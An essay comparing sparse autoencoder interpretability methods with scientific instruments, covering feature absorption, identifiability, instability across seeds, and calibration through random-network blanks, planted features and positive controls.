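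The problem remains if the data also include inputs that lie on the axes. Suppose French statements give (1, 0), English questions give (0, 1) and French questions give (1, 1), and all three are equally common. With a dictionary of the two axes, the sparsity penalty averages 1.33*λ* per input. Adding the diagonal as a third direction lowers this to 1.14*λ*. The autoencoder then has a feature that looks like "French" but is inactive on French questions, because the diagonal feature represents them instead. Barez and colleagues describe the same failure, called feature absorption, in real autoencoders. A feature for words that start with S may be inactive on the word "short" because a separate feature for "short" already includes the starts-with-S direction.

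### What a theory of the instrument can vouch for

One standard reason to trust an instrument is a theory of how it works. Someone who knows how a lens bends light can work out which parts of an image come from the lens. Sparse autoencoders have a theory of this kind too. The penalty always pulls feature activations towards zero by a predictable amount, an effect called shrinkage. In the example above with *λ* = 0.2, a feature activation of 1.41 would rebuild the vector exactly, but the loss is lowest at 1.31, which gives a rebuilt vector of about (0.93, 0.93). Shrinkage follows from the formula, whatever network the vector came from. Researchers have corrected it with new designs such as TopK, much as opticians learned to cancel colour errors by combining two kinds of glass.

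Shrinkage is an error in the size of a feature's activation. To justify the *choice* of features, the theory has to explain why a sparse decomposition should be the right one, and its explanation is that the network itself stores its features as sparse combinations of directions. Optics contains no such claim about specimens. In *Microscopes*, Hacking stresses that the physics used in microscopy is entirely independent of the cells or crystals under study. A biologist who doubts that some structure in a cell is real can still accept the theory of diffraction, which Abbe could work out on ruled gratings. But someone who doubts that the network uses superposition has equal reason to doubt the method.

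The argument is circular if a researcher trains an autoencoder, finds that each activation vector needs only a few dozen features, and concludes that the network's features are sparse. A TopK autoencoder with *k* = 32 never uses more than 32 features per activation vector, whatever the data. The existence of a good sparse dictionary also does little to settle whether the network's features are sparse. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) analyses what the best dictionary looks like for data in general, including data that no sparse process produced.

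The method can fail in ways that its own loss does not rule out. The reconstruction may be poor, or the features may make no sense to anyone. Besides a low loss, Bricken and colleagues want to be able to describe the inputs that activate a feature, to find that changing the feature affects later computation in a way that fits the description, and to account for much of what the layer does. Their loss doesn't refer to the network's output, so effects on the output are an independent check. Sensible labels are weaker evidence than they seem if a network with random weights would yield equally sensible ones. Still, these checks could count against the superposition hypothesis, so using it here is not circular.

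The superposition hypothesis predicts rather little compared with other theories that experimenters rely on. Physicists used theory to predict the W boson's mass before anyone had measured it. Researchers cannot use the superposition hypothesis to predict how many features a layer has, and the number they find depends on the size of the dictionary. For example, Barez and colleagues describe how one feature for the word "bank" in a small dictionary may split into "investment bank" and "river bank" in a larger one.

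Hacking would probably not be much troubled by a weak theory, given how well microscopists managed before Abbe. Even in 1910, the best English microscopes, whose makers worked mostly from experience, were at least as sharp as those from Zeiss, which had Abbe's theory. *Microscopes* also describes a case in which the theory was overturned. Chemists used the field emission microscope to make pictures of large molecules, which they took for something like shadows, produced by absorption. The pictures later turned out to come from diffraction, but people still regarded them as correct.

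This is a good reason not to dismiss sparse autoencoders just because nobody fully understands them. But when chemists changed their minds about the field emission microscope, the pictures stayed the same. The theory of sparse features is written into the autoencoder's loss, so a researcher who adopts a different idea of what features are has to change the loss, which changes the list of features. Microscope makers could also easily tell whether a new lens was better by checking whether it separated the fine parallel lines on the shell of a diatom, a tiny sea organism. Bricken and colleagues report that they spent a long time looking for a similar measure for autoencoders and found nothing satisfactory.

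### When the mathematics guarantees a single answer

An older body of mathematics does better than this. A method is identifiable if the data and the stated criteria together single out one answer. Mathematicians have proved that if data really are sums of a few directions from some dictionary, and those directions are distinct enough, the dictionary and the feature activations can be recovered, apart from their order and scale.

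When a dictionary's directions are not distinct enough, the same vector can be split in several equally sparse ways. For example, a dictionary might contain the two axes, the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) and the other diagonal (0.71, −0.71). The vector (2, 1) then equals 2 times the first axis plus 1 times the second, 1 times the first axis plus 1.41 times the first diagonal, and 2.12 times the first diagonal plus 0.71 times the other. All three splits are exact and use two features, so limiting each input to two features does not determine which split to use, even when the dictionary is fixed.

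Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, any encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs the data just as accurately but uses different features on some inputs. Two autoencoders could therefore have the same dictionary directions but differ in which features they mark as present in a given sentence.

The classical condition that excludes this is the restricted isometry property. For any feature activations *z* with only a few non-zero entries, the rebuilt vector *Dz* must have nearly the same length as *z*:

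(1 − *δ*)‖*z*‖² ≤ ‖*Dz*‖² ≤ (1 + *δ*)‖*z*‖²

with *δ* small. The dictionary above violates it badly. If we add the two axes and subtract 1.41 of the first diagonal, the result is the zero vector, although ‖*z*‖² is 4. Nobody can check the condition for a large dictionary, since there are far too many combinations of features. Nelson and colleagues weaken it to cover only combinations that occur in the data, and they report that the dictionaries their autoencoders learn in practice approximately satisfy it.

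Researchers disagree about how often these conditions hold in language models. Barez and colleagues think that dictionaries for large language models will probably inevitably contain many similar directions. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), autoencoders fully recover the features behind some data only if those features are extremely sparse, and otherwise some come out too weak and others disappear. Some researchers have instead retrained the language model together with its autoencoder, so that its activations consist of a few well-separated directions. This resembles Hacking's lettered grid, which people trust because they made it that way. The guarantee covers the retrained model but not the original.

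### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Nobody can list every possible explanation of a large network and count how many fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for networks small enough to allow it. They first trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simple logic gates can compute XOR in many ways. For example, they can check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1, or they can check separately for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". An explanation had to identify which algorithm the network follows and which neurons carry out each step.

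They searched in two ways. In the first, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give every correct answer when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fit its activations, and found an average of about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. In the second, they started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced an internal value with the value from a different input and checked that the output changed as the algorithm implied. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each.

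As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 interpretations by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 matches by the second. No network had exactly one interpretation by the first method, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match by the second. Méloux and colleagues considered choosing the simplest explanation, but in their experiments this did not narrow the choice to one either.

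These counts include cases in which different neurons implement the same algorithm, and many of the 85 circuits must overlap heavily. XOR is also a very simple task, which leaves a lot of room for alternatives. When the networks had to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but it stopped falling significantly after four. A language model has to do vastly more than four things, and it may have far fewer explanations than these counts suggest. Méloux and colleagues accept that this is possible, but reply that someone would have to show why the problem goes away at a larger scale.

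The experiment does show that more data would not have helped. The network has only four basic inputs, so no cases were left unseen, and every activation and weight was available. The explanations that survived had passed the tests that interpretability researchers use, including intervention.

Williams and colleagues criticise the assumption that there is one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. Similarly, Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. This approach works for explanations at different levels, which can all be true together. But Méloux and colleagues deliberately fixed the purpose and the level, so many of their explanations contradict one another about what the network computes on the way to its answer.

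Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue, by contrast, that a network has one ideal explanation, given by its own internal steps. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer. This criterion excludes an algorithm that reaches the right answer by the wrong steps. It doesn't help choose how to split the vector (1, 1), because a description using the two axes and one using the diagonal both match the activations perfectly.

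### The same training with a different random seed

Researchers can't count all the decompositions of a large language model, but they can run the same method twice and compare the results. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, a Meta language model with 8 billion weights. The autoencoders differed only in their seed, the number that determines their random starting weights. Each had about 131,000 features, and only about 30% of the features in one had a counterpart in the other.

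Because the features come in no particular order, Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one list with exactly one in the other, maximizing the pairs' average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. They called a feature shared if it got the same partner whether they compared encoder weights or decoder directions, and if both cosines were at least 0.7. This threshold is lenient in that it would count the axis (1, 0) and the diagonal in the earlier example, whose cosine is 0.707, as the same direction. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to a right angle, so a cosine of 0.7 is very unlikely to arise by chance.

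On a much smaller model, Pythia 160M, two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, shared 42% of them. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine, about 35% of the features still appeared in only one. Many of these unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in the citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its closest match in another run had to do with characters inside longer words.

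The results only partly fit the idea that each autoencoder finds a sample from a larger, fixed stock of real features. In support of it, the features that were active most often tended to be shared, and longer training increased the overlap. But larger dictionaries overlapped less than smaller ones, whereas larger samples from a fixed stock should overlap more. Larger dictionaries may also draw finer distinctions, so that the stock grows with the dictionary, but this explanation gives up the idea of a fixed stock.

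The 30% figure comes from one autoencoder design at one size. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the older design, which uses the penalty described above, than with TopK, and earlier studies of small autoencoders on GPT-2 found that over 90% of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the shape of the loss, which has many low points, and gradient descent settles into one near where it started. They recommend treating the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not as the list of features the network truly uses. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to report how stable their features are across seeds.

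Better design can reduce the instability. Nelson and colleagues let feature activations be negative, so that the dictionary doesn't need separate directions for opposites, and made other small changes to the architecture and training. Their autoencoders were more stable and also rebuilt the activations more accurately. A method that gives different answers each time can't be finding the true features reliably, but a stable method may still give the same wrong answer every time. For example, fitting a straight line by least squares to a set of points on a curve always gives the same line. As Nelson and colleagues point out, we would need access to the true features to check whether the method had found them.

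### Features as unseen entities

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's comparison of features with subatomic particles suggests that detection is still a problem even when every activation can be read. Researchers can read activations directly, but they have to infer from them whether a feature is present in an input. This inference can produce false alarms, as with the reading of 0.31 in the pentagon, and misses, as with the feature for words that start with S. Like particle physicists, researchers have to choose a threshold.

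Thermal vibrations in LIGO come from the detector, so physicists try to remove as much of them as they can, but interference between features is in the network, and the next layer receives it too. Removing it completely may produce a cleaner version of the activations than the one the network works with. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder partly for this reason. They worried that stronger dictionary learning methods could recover features that the network cannot use, and a sparse autoencoder's encoder is similar to an ordinary layer. Nelson and colleagues consider this simplicity a weakness because such an encoder probably cannot find the solutions that the uniqueness theorems are about. Researchers may therefore have to choose between a method with a theoretical guarantee and one that is no more powerful than the network.

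It is also less clear with features than with particles what a successful detection would have found. Williams and colleagues note that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a direction, and for the thing in the input that it stands for, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge.

Elhage and colleagues tried three definitions of a feature and were not fully satisfied with any. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat". If only properties that people can understand count, then a network that predicts how proteins fold could not have a feature for a chemical structure that chemists have yet to discover. They prefer to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular. Under this definition, whether a network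 has a feature also depends on what would happen in a larger network, which usually nobody has trained. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, but they count the appearance of similar features in different networks as evidence for the first view.

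## Blank controls and calibration on systems whose workings are known

A chemist who tests river water for lead also runs the whole procedure on pure water as a blank control. If the pure water seems to contain lead, the lead came from the glassware or the chemicals, and the river result means little. To calibrate the instrument, she tests water to which she has added a known amount of lead and checks whether the reading matches. A blank control catches false alarms, while calibration also catches an instrument that misses lead or gets the amount wrong.

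Neither blank controls nor calibration depends on a theory of how the instrument works. That makes them attractive for sparse autoencoders, whose theory rests on a disputed claim about the networks. But both checks need an object whose contents are known in some other way, and it is not always clear where that knowledge could come from.

### The experimenters' regress

Decades before LIGO, the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves with large metal bars. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. Harry Collins, who studied the dispute, argued that the experimenters' regress kept the experiments from settling it. To know which detectors were good, physicists had to know whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, and only a good detector could show that. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*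 (Perovic, 2017) reports Collins's conclusion that scientists escape this circle through an agreement essentially external to the experiments.

Calibration often uses a surrogate signal, a stand-in for the thing experimenters hope to find, so its results can be disputed on the grounds that the surrogate doesn't resemble the real signal. Weber's critics sent pulses of known energy into the detectors to see how well each group's analysis picked them up. Weber replied that real gravitational pulses were longer than expected, and that his own analysis was better at detecting long pulses.

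Allan Franklin, answering Collins in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, thinks the gravitational-wave dispute was not typical. In most experiments the surrogate is clearly adequate, and where there is doubt physicists work hard to remove it. He also cites a case Collins himself studied, in which a physicist named Harrison had great trouble building a type of laser, although he had built such lasers before and knew the experts. Nobody disputed whether a given laser worked, because a working one could vaporise concrete. Collins conceded that this readily broke the circle.

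Boyd (2021), in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, explains why calibration need not be circular. A useful calibration uses a signal other than the one the experiment is meant to detect. It therefore relies on earlier procedures, which rely on others, and eventually on assumptions that physicists adopt tentatively and may have to revise. Boyd also mentions the OPERA experiment, whose physicists reported neutrinos travelling faster than light and revised the claim when they identified a disconnected cable. This correction was not circular, because the fault could be found without knowing how fast neutrinos travel.

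Interpretability faces a similar regress. A good autoencoder finds the features a network really uses, but the only lists of those features that researchers can compare it with came from similar methods. They have no independent evidence of success comparable to vaporised concrete. Instead, they have relied on signs that a good autoencoder ought to show, such as accurate reconstruction and features with sensible labels. A blank control can show whether a bad autoencoder, or one with nothing to find, would show the same signs.

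### Networks with random weights

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found small regions of the salmon's brain whose activity correlated with the emotional content. They had tested a huge number of regions without correcting for how many would pass by chance.

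In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues use "dead salmon" to mean a case where a full analysis of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism still produces an explanation. They list many examples from the literature on neural networks. For instance, researchers showed in 2018 that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, can look just as plausible after the network's weights are randomised.

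A neuroscientist who wants a blank needs a physical specimen, such as the dead salmon used to test fMRI analysis. An interpretability researcher can copy a network's architecture, fill it with random weights and run the same analysis on it. Researchers can also make many intermediate blanks, for example by randomising a single layer, rotating the activation vectors at random, shuffling the data labels or stopping the training early. Several of these take no more compute than running the network once.

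In a small demonstration, Méloux and colleagues randomised all the weights of BERT, an older language model from Google. They ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activation vectors over each sentence, and looked for directions in each layer's activations that correlated with whether the review was positive. Several correlations passed the usual 5% threshold. The researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, and they say a correction would probably remove these results, as it did for the salmon.

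The more troubling result came from a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a property of the input from recorded activations. A probe on the random network predicted whether a review was positive clearly better than guessing. A random layer scrambles the numbers that represent the words but rarely destroys the differences between them, so a probe can still learn to associate "dreadful" with bad reviews. The activations carry this information even though the network has learned nothing about reviews.

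So Méloux and colleagues propose comparing every result with results from random networks instead of with guessing. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and to *B* random ones, and computes

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

A small *p* means that a network with random weights would seldom do as well. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 can be enough to fall below the usual 0.05 threshold.

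Probes on 100 random copies of BERT served as a blank control for probes on the trained network. On film reviews, probes at every layer of the trained network did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. When the task was to label each word as a noun, verb and so on, only probes on the middle layers significantly beat the control. A third test probed Pythia 160M for the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using control copies with random layers but the trained embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. This fell to about 38% by the end of the random layers but rose slightly through the trained ones, and by the final layers the difference was far too large to be chance.

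Unlike a comparison with guessing, these comparisons measure how much the trained layers add to what the words already supply, which is usually what people want to know when they ask what a network has learned. As Méloux and colleagues point out, the results don't show that the other layers lack grammatical information.

### How a program scores a label

A dictionary can contain tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label, so researchers have a language model write the labels, which they then test automatically. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this method.

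1. Collect up to 15 passages of text that activate the feature most strongly, and have a language model write a short description of what they share.
2. Collect 100 passages for a test: 50 that activate the feature, at varying strengths, and 50 random ones that don't.
3. Give a second copy of the language model the description and have it guess, for each of the 100 passages, whether the feature is active.
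4. The score is the share of correct guesses. Guessing at random gives about 0.5.

A poor label can still score well. If a feature is active only on the word "bank" when it means the side of a river, the label "the word *bank*" is far too broad, yet it gets nearly every passage right because the random passages rarely contain the word. A label that is too narrow lowers the score more, but one that misses half of the active passages still scores (25 + 50)/100, or 0.75.

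In another, older version, a language model predicts the strength of the feature on every token, and the score depends on how closely the predictions follow the real activations. This takes a lot of compute. In "detection" scoring, the language model picks out the passages that activate the feature. In "fuzzing", certain tokens in each passage are marked, and the language model judges whether the marks fall where the feature is active.

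All these scores measure how well a label predicts when a feature is active, regardless of whether the rest of the network uses the feature. That would matter less if unused features were hard to label, which a blank control can test.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the test on Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. Pythia models are transformers, the design behind most current language models. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the normal models and on three kinds of blank. For the first, they replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the trained weights. For the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. For the third, they used the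 models as they were before training.

They then had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped at many layers. In many settings, the autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of the random version about as well as those of the trained one. A researcher could not tell from these measures whether the network had learned anything.

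In a fourth control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding in the trained network with fresh random noise every time the token occurred, so the activations no longer had any stable connection with the text. The scores fell almost to chance, which means the method doesn't simply invent features and labels out of noise, as the analysis of the salmon did.

A random network that reads text is a less clean blank than pure water is in a test for lead, because text already has a sparse structure. Any given word or topic is absent from most passages. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve this structure, or even strengthen it. If so, an autoencoder that finds a feature for the word "Tuesday" in a random network has correctly found something in the activations, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network learned it.

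The features did differ in what they responded to. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity is spread across tokens. A feature active on a single token gets a low value, and one active on many gets a high value. In the trained models the value rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it was lower and did not rise in this way. Their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens, which makes them very easy to label.

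The gap between trained and random networks also depended on size. In the smallest Pythia models, labels for the trained network scored clearly higher than labels for the random ones, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in their one-layer model. The gap narrowed as the models grew, so checks on small models may make researchers overconfident about large ones. The training data probably matters too. Heap and colleagues mention an earlier study of networks trained on chess games, where autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way that words are, so a random network has less structure to pass on from its input.

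### Autoencoders with random parts

Researchers can also use the instrument as the blank. Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network, Google's Gemma 2 2B, and randomised parts of the autoencoder. If autoencoders score well because they learn the right features, one that can't learn them should score badly.

The researchers used three such baselines. In the first, the dictionary's directions are random and stay fixed during training. In the second, the encoder's weights are random and fixed, so chance largely determines which inputs activate each feature, though the program still learns the activation threshold. In the third, the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it can turn by at most about 37 degrees.

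They compared the baselines with fully trained autoencoders on labelling scores, sparse probing and causal editing. In sparse probing, the researcher takes a concept such as positive sentiment, finds the one feature whose activity differs most between texts with the concept and texts without it, and tests how well that feature alone classifies new texts. In causal editing, the researcher changes some features to make the network place Paris in Japan while still saying that people in Paris speak French. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it leaves everything else alone.

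The best baseline scores are close to those of the trained autoencoders, at 0.87 against 0.90 on labelling, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But these baseline scores don't all come from the same baseline. The following table gives the results for one design of autoencoder at one layer, averaged over three seeds. The first column of numbers is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction accounts for.

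| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions within 37° of a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The autoencoder that matched the fully trained one at editing had directions that could change during training. With fixed random directions, the editing score fell to 0.55. Across all the designs, layers and models in the main comparison, the fully trained autoencoder did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, and it explained significantly more of the variance in all 30. Training therefore makes a difference, but the difference is smaller and less consistent than a good test of whether an autoencoder has found the right features should show.

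The third baseline is also doubtful as a blank. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of lying within 37 degrees of any given true feature, but a direction can be useful without being that close. Suppose *d* is a random starting direction and *f* is a true feature at right angles to it, as is nearly always roughly the case. The direction 0.8*d* + 0.6*f* has a cosine of 0.8 with *d*, so it just satisfies the constraint, and a cosine of 0.6 with *f*, which is a substantial move towards the true feature. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. This suggests that the freedom to move helps somewhat, though scores stayed fairly high without much of it.

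Fixed random directions get strong probing scores for a different reason. The test picks the best of the dictionary's 73,728 features for each concept, and with that many candidates, some are bound to correlate with the concept by chance, just as some voxels in the salmon's brain appeared active.

At a later layer of the same network, the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.51 on editing, and every baseline scored between 0.49 and 0.51. A measure that gives everything nearly the same score cannot distinguish good autoencoders from bad ones, so this result does not show that the trained autoencoder was as bad as a random one. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves, which seems the right reading of the evidence. They recommend that anyone with a new design show that it clearly beats these baselines.

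### A chip that engineers fully understand

Blank controls can discredit a measure, but showing that a method finds what is there requires a system whose workings are known. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, chose the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and written a simulator that reproduces the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording therefore had complete access to their system, as interpretability researchers do today. Unlike those researchers, they were studying a system that people already understand, because engineers designed the chip and students learn how it works.

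Jonas and Kording knew what a good explanation of the processor would look like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses it to move numbers between a few small stores called registers or to do arithmetic on them. Its arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording applied popular methods from neuroscience to the processor while it ran three video games, to see whether the methods would produce anything like this description.

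Jonas and Kording used a method that others had developed to classify neurons by their connections, and it sorted the transistors into several types. Some types corresponded to a function, such as holding a bit of memory. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups reflected a mixture of local and larger-scale wiring. Jonas and Kording found the result impressive at first sight but little help in understanding how the processor works.

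Jonas and Kording also removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only a single game, so one could claim to have found the Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion grossly misleading, because those transistors are parts of things like adders, which the other games happened not to need in the same way.

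Every measurement in this experiment was correct, and so was every statement about which transistor's removal stopped which game. The error was in the name "Donkey Kong transistor", which is the same kind of label as "dog head". Jonas and Kording note that they might have learned more if the processor had repeated a single simple operation. Interpretability researchers can arrange this more easily than neuroscientists can.

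A neuroscientist could object that methods designed for brains shouldn't have to work on chips, just as a clinical thermometer doesn't have to work in an oven. Jonas and Kording accept that brains and chips differ greatly, for instance in noise and redundancy. But they think many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it has few parts, all alike, and behaves the same way every time. Their argument is strongest for methods whose users claim to find functional organisation in general, because an engineer would agree that the chip has it.

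### Planted features and planted mechanisms

A more direct way to calibrate sparse autoencoders is to test them on data with known features, much as a chemist tests an instrument on water with a known amount of lead added. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation vector by adding up about 20 of them, with random strengths. The data fit the superposition hypothesis exactly. They also gave the autoencoders the correct number of features and the correct number active at once, neither of which anyone can determine for a real network.

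They tried four popular designs, counting a feature as recovered if some direction in the dictionary had a cosine similarity of more than 0.8 with it. When all the features were equally common, three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features; one of them recovered 3 out of 3,200. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%.

Korznikov and colleagues then made some features much rarer than others, as they seem to be in real networks. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The reconstruction error was therefore little help in judging how many features a design had recovered. An autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs fairly well by learning the common directions and combining wrong directions to approximate the rest,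 just as the diagonal and the axes could both rebuild the vector (1, 1).

Korznikov and colleagues made the features in this test independent of one another, which they say makes it easier than a realistic case. But 20 active features in 100 dimensions is crowded. Their autoencoders for Gemma used 160 features per vector in 2,304 dimensions, nearly three times as many dimensions per feature. If the network really uses about that many features, the synthetic test is harder in this respect than the real one. Even so, the test shows that a reconstruction accuracy of about 70% doesn't guarantee that the features are right.

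Planting features tests whether a method can find the right parts of a network. To test whether it can also find how the parts work together, researchers can plant a mechanism by writing the network themselves. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux and colleagues, gives about the smallest possible example. Two internal units each copy the input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A true description of this network has to include both units, but the usual search for a circuit accepts the first alone, the second alone, or both together. Requiring the smallest circuit rules out the correct answer. The failure comes from redundant pathways, and it would be hard to notice in a network whose mechanism was unknown.

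Training a network towards a chosen aim is easier than writing one, but it gives a weaker calibration. The researcher knows what the network does and can check whether an instrument reveals it, but gradient descent still determines how the network does it. In the earlier experiment by Méloux, Portet and colleagues, the networks were known to compute XOR, yet tens of thousands of explanations of how they did so remained. A method that correctly reports a trained-in aim has therefore passed a real test, but the result is little evidence that its explanations of the steps are correct.

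### When the positive control fails

Chemists can add a known amount of lead to the actual river water instead of pure water, in case something in the river interferes with the test. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) similarly tests instruments inside the networks they are supposed to measure. It is a single-author preprint about his own research on how language models refuse harmful requests.

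One question in that research was whether the decision to refuse uses the network's representation of moral content. Reblitz-Richardson represents a concept as a direction, the average activation vector on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. He took three dimensions that span the moral directions and measured the fraction of the refusal direction's length that lies within them. The fraction is 0 if the refusal direction is perpendicular to all three dimensions and 1 if it lies entirely within them. A low value would suggest that refusal has little to do with morality in this network.

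To interpret the value, he compared it with a blank and a positive control. For the blank, he drew random directions with the same overall spread as the real activations, and 95% of them scored below 0.557. For the positive control, a test that should give a high reading, he left out known moral directions one at a time and measured how much of each lay within the space spanned by the others. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, at the last token before the model's answer begins, these directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47, so the measure did not distinguish them from random ones.

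The reason is that the activations at that token vary in only a few directions. Reblitz-Richardson measures this with the participation ratio, (Σ*λ*)²/Σ*λ*², where each *λ* is the variance along one of the main directions. The ratio is 10 if the variance is spread equally over ten directions and 1 if it all lies along one. At this token it is 14.7, although the vectors have thousands of entries. In a space of about 15 dimensions, a random direction typically has about √(3/14.7), or 0.45, of its length inside any given three-dimensional subspace, so the moral directions could hardly stand out from random ones.

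Without the positive control, a researcher might have measured the refusal direction, got a low value, and concluded that refusal doesn't depend on morality. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the measurement can't show absence at this token, though it works at tokens in the body of the request. The low value looked ordinary and gave no sign of a fault, as with the editing scores at the later layer of Gemma.

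A blank control can also fail. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single coordinate of the activation vector carries 59% of the variance. Random directions with the same spread as the activations nearly all point along that coordinate, and the 95th percentile of their scores can reach 0.92, so almost nothing could stand out above them. Reblitz-Richardson corrects for this by rescaling every coordinate to the same spread before comparing.

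Another of his checks is closer to calibration in the chemist's sense. Researchers often split the vector that passes between layers into the contributions of individual components, to see which ones write a certain direction. The contributions should add up to the total, which researchers can read exactly. In OLMo-3 they added up to 3.05 times the total, because the method ignored a step in which that network rescales each contribution before adding it. Including the step brought the ratio to 0.9999. An earlier version of the check had passed the faulty result because it only rejected ratios below 0.90.

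The evidence is limited. Reblitz-Richardson documents six failures of this kind across four models, each in only one or two of them, and no other research group has repeated the work. Some of the supporting audits are not public. But the methodological point of the OLMo-3 case needs little outside support, because one failed positive control is enough to show that a low reading can be uninformative.

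### From a known system to an unknown one

Hacking's metal grid is a good surrogate for a cell because the optics of a microscope do not depend on the specimen. There is no equally general reason to expect an autoencoder that recovers planted features to recover the features of a language model. Its success depends on how the features are arranged, how often they occur and which ones occur together, which are the things a researcher wants to find out.

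TopK recovered nearly all the planted features when they were equally common and less than half when some were rare, although only their frequencies had changed. To know which result to expect in a real network, a researcher would have to know how common its features are. Korznikov and colleagues chose their uneven frequencies to match those that other researchers had found in practice with sparse autoencoders, so the judgement that the surrogate was realistic depended on the instrument under test. This is Collins's circle again, but it isn't hopeless. As Boyd says of physics, people can start from a tentative assumption and revise it when results go against it. A researcher can at least test a method under a wide range of frequencies and see where it breaks down.

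Failures on planted data carry over to real networks more readily than successes do. The three designs that recovered fewer than a tenth of the features were tested on data made to fit their own theory, with the correct settings supplied. There is little reason to expect them to recover more from a network where the theory may be false and nobody knows the right settings. Success on planted data justifies only a test on something harder. Even a failure carries over only if the method should have been able to pass the test, as the example of the thermometer in the oven shows.

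Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's success with planted features is probably an artefact of the simplified data, because on Gemma, TopK autoencoders with random parts did nearly as well as fully trained ones, as with the other designs. This doesn't quite follow. They mainly argue that the scores used on real networks can't distinguish learned features from random ones. If so, those scores can't show whether TopK learned the real features.

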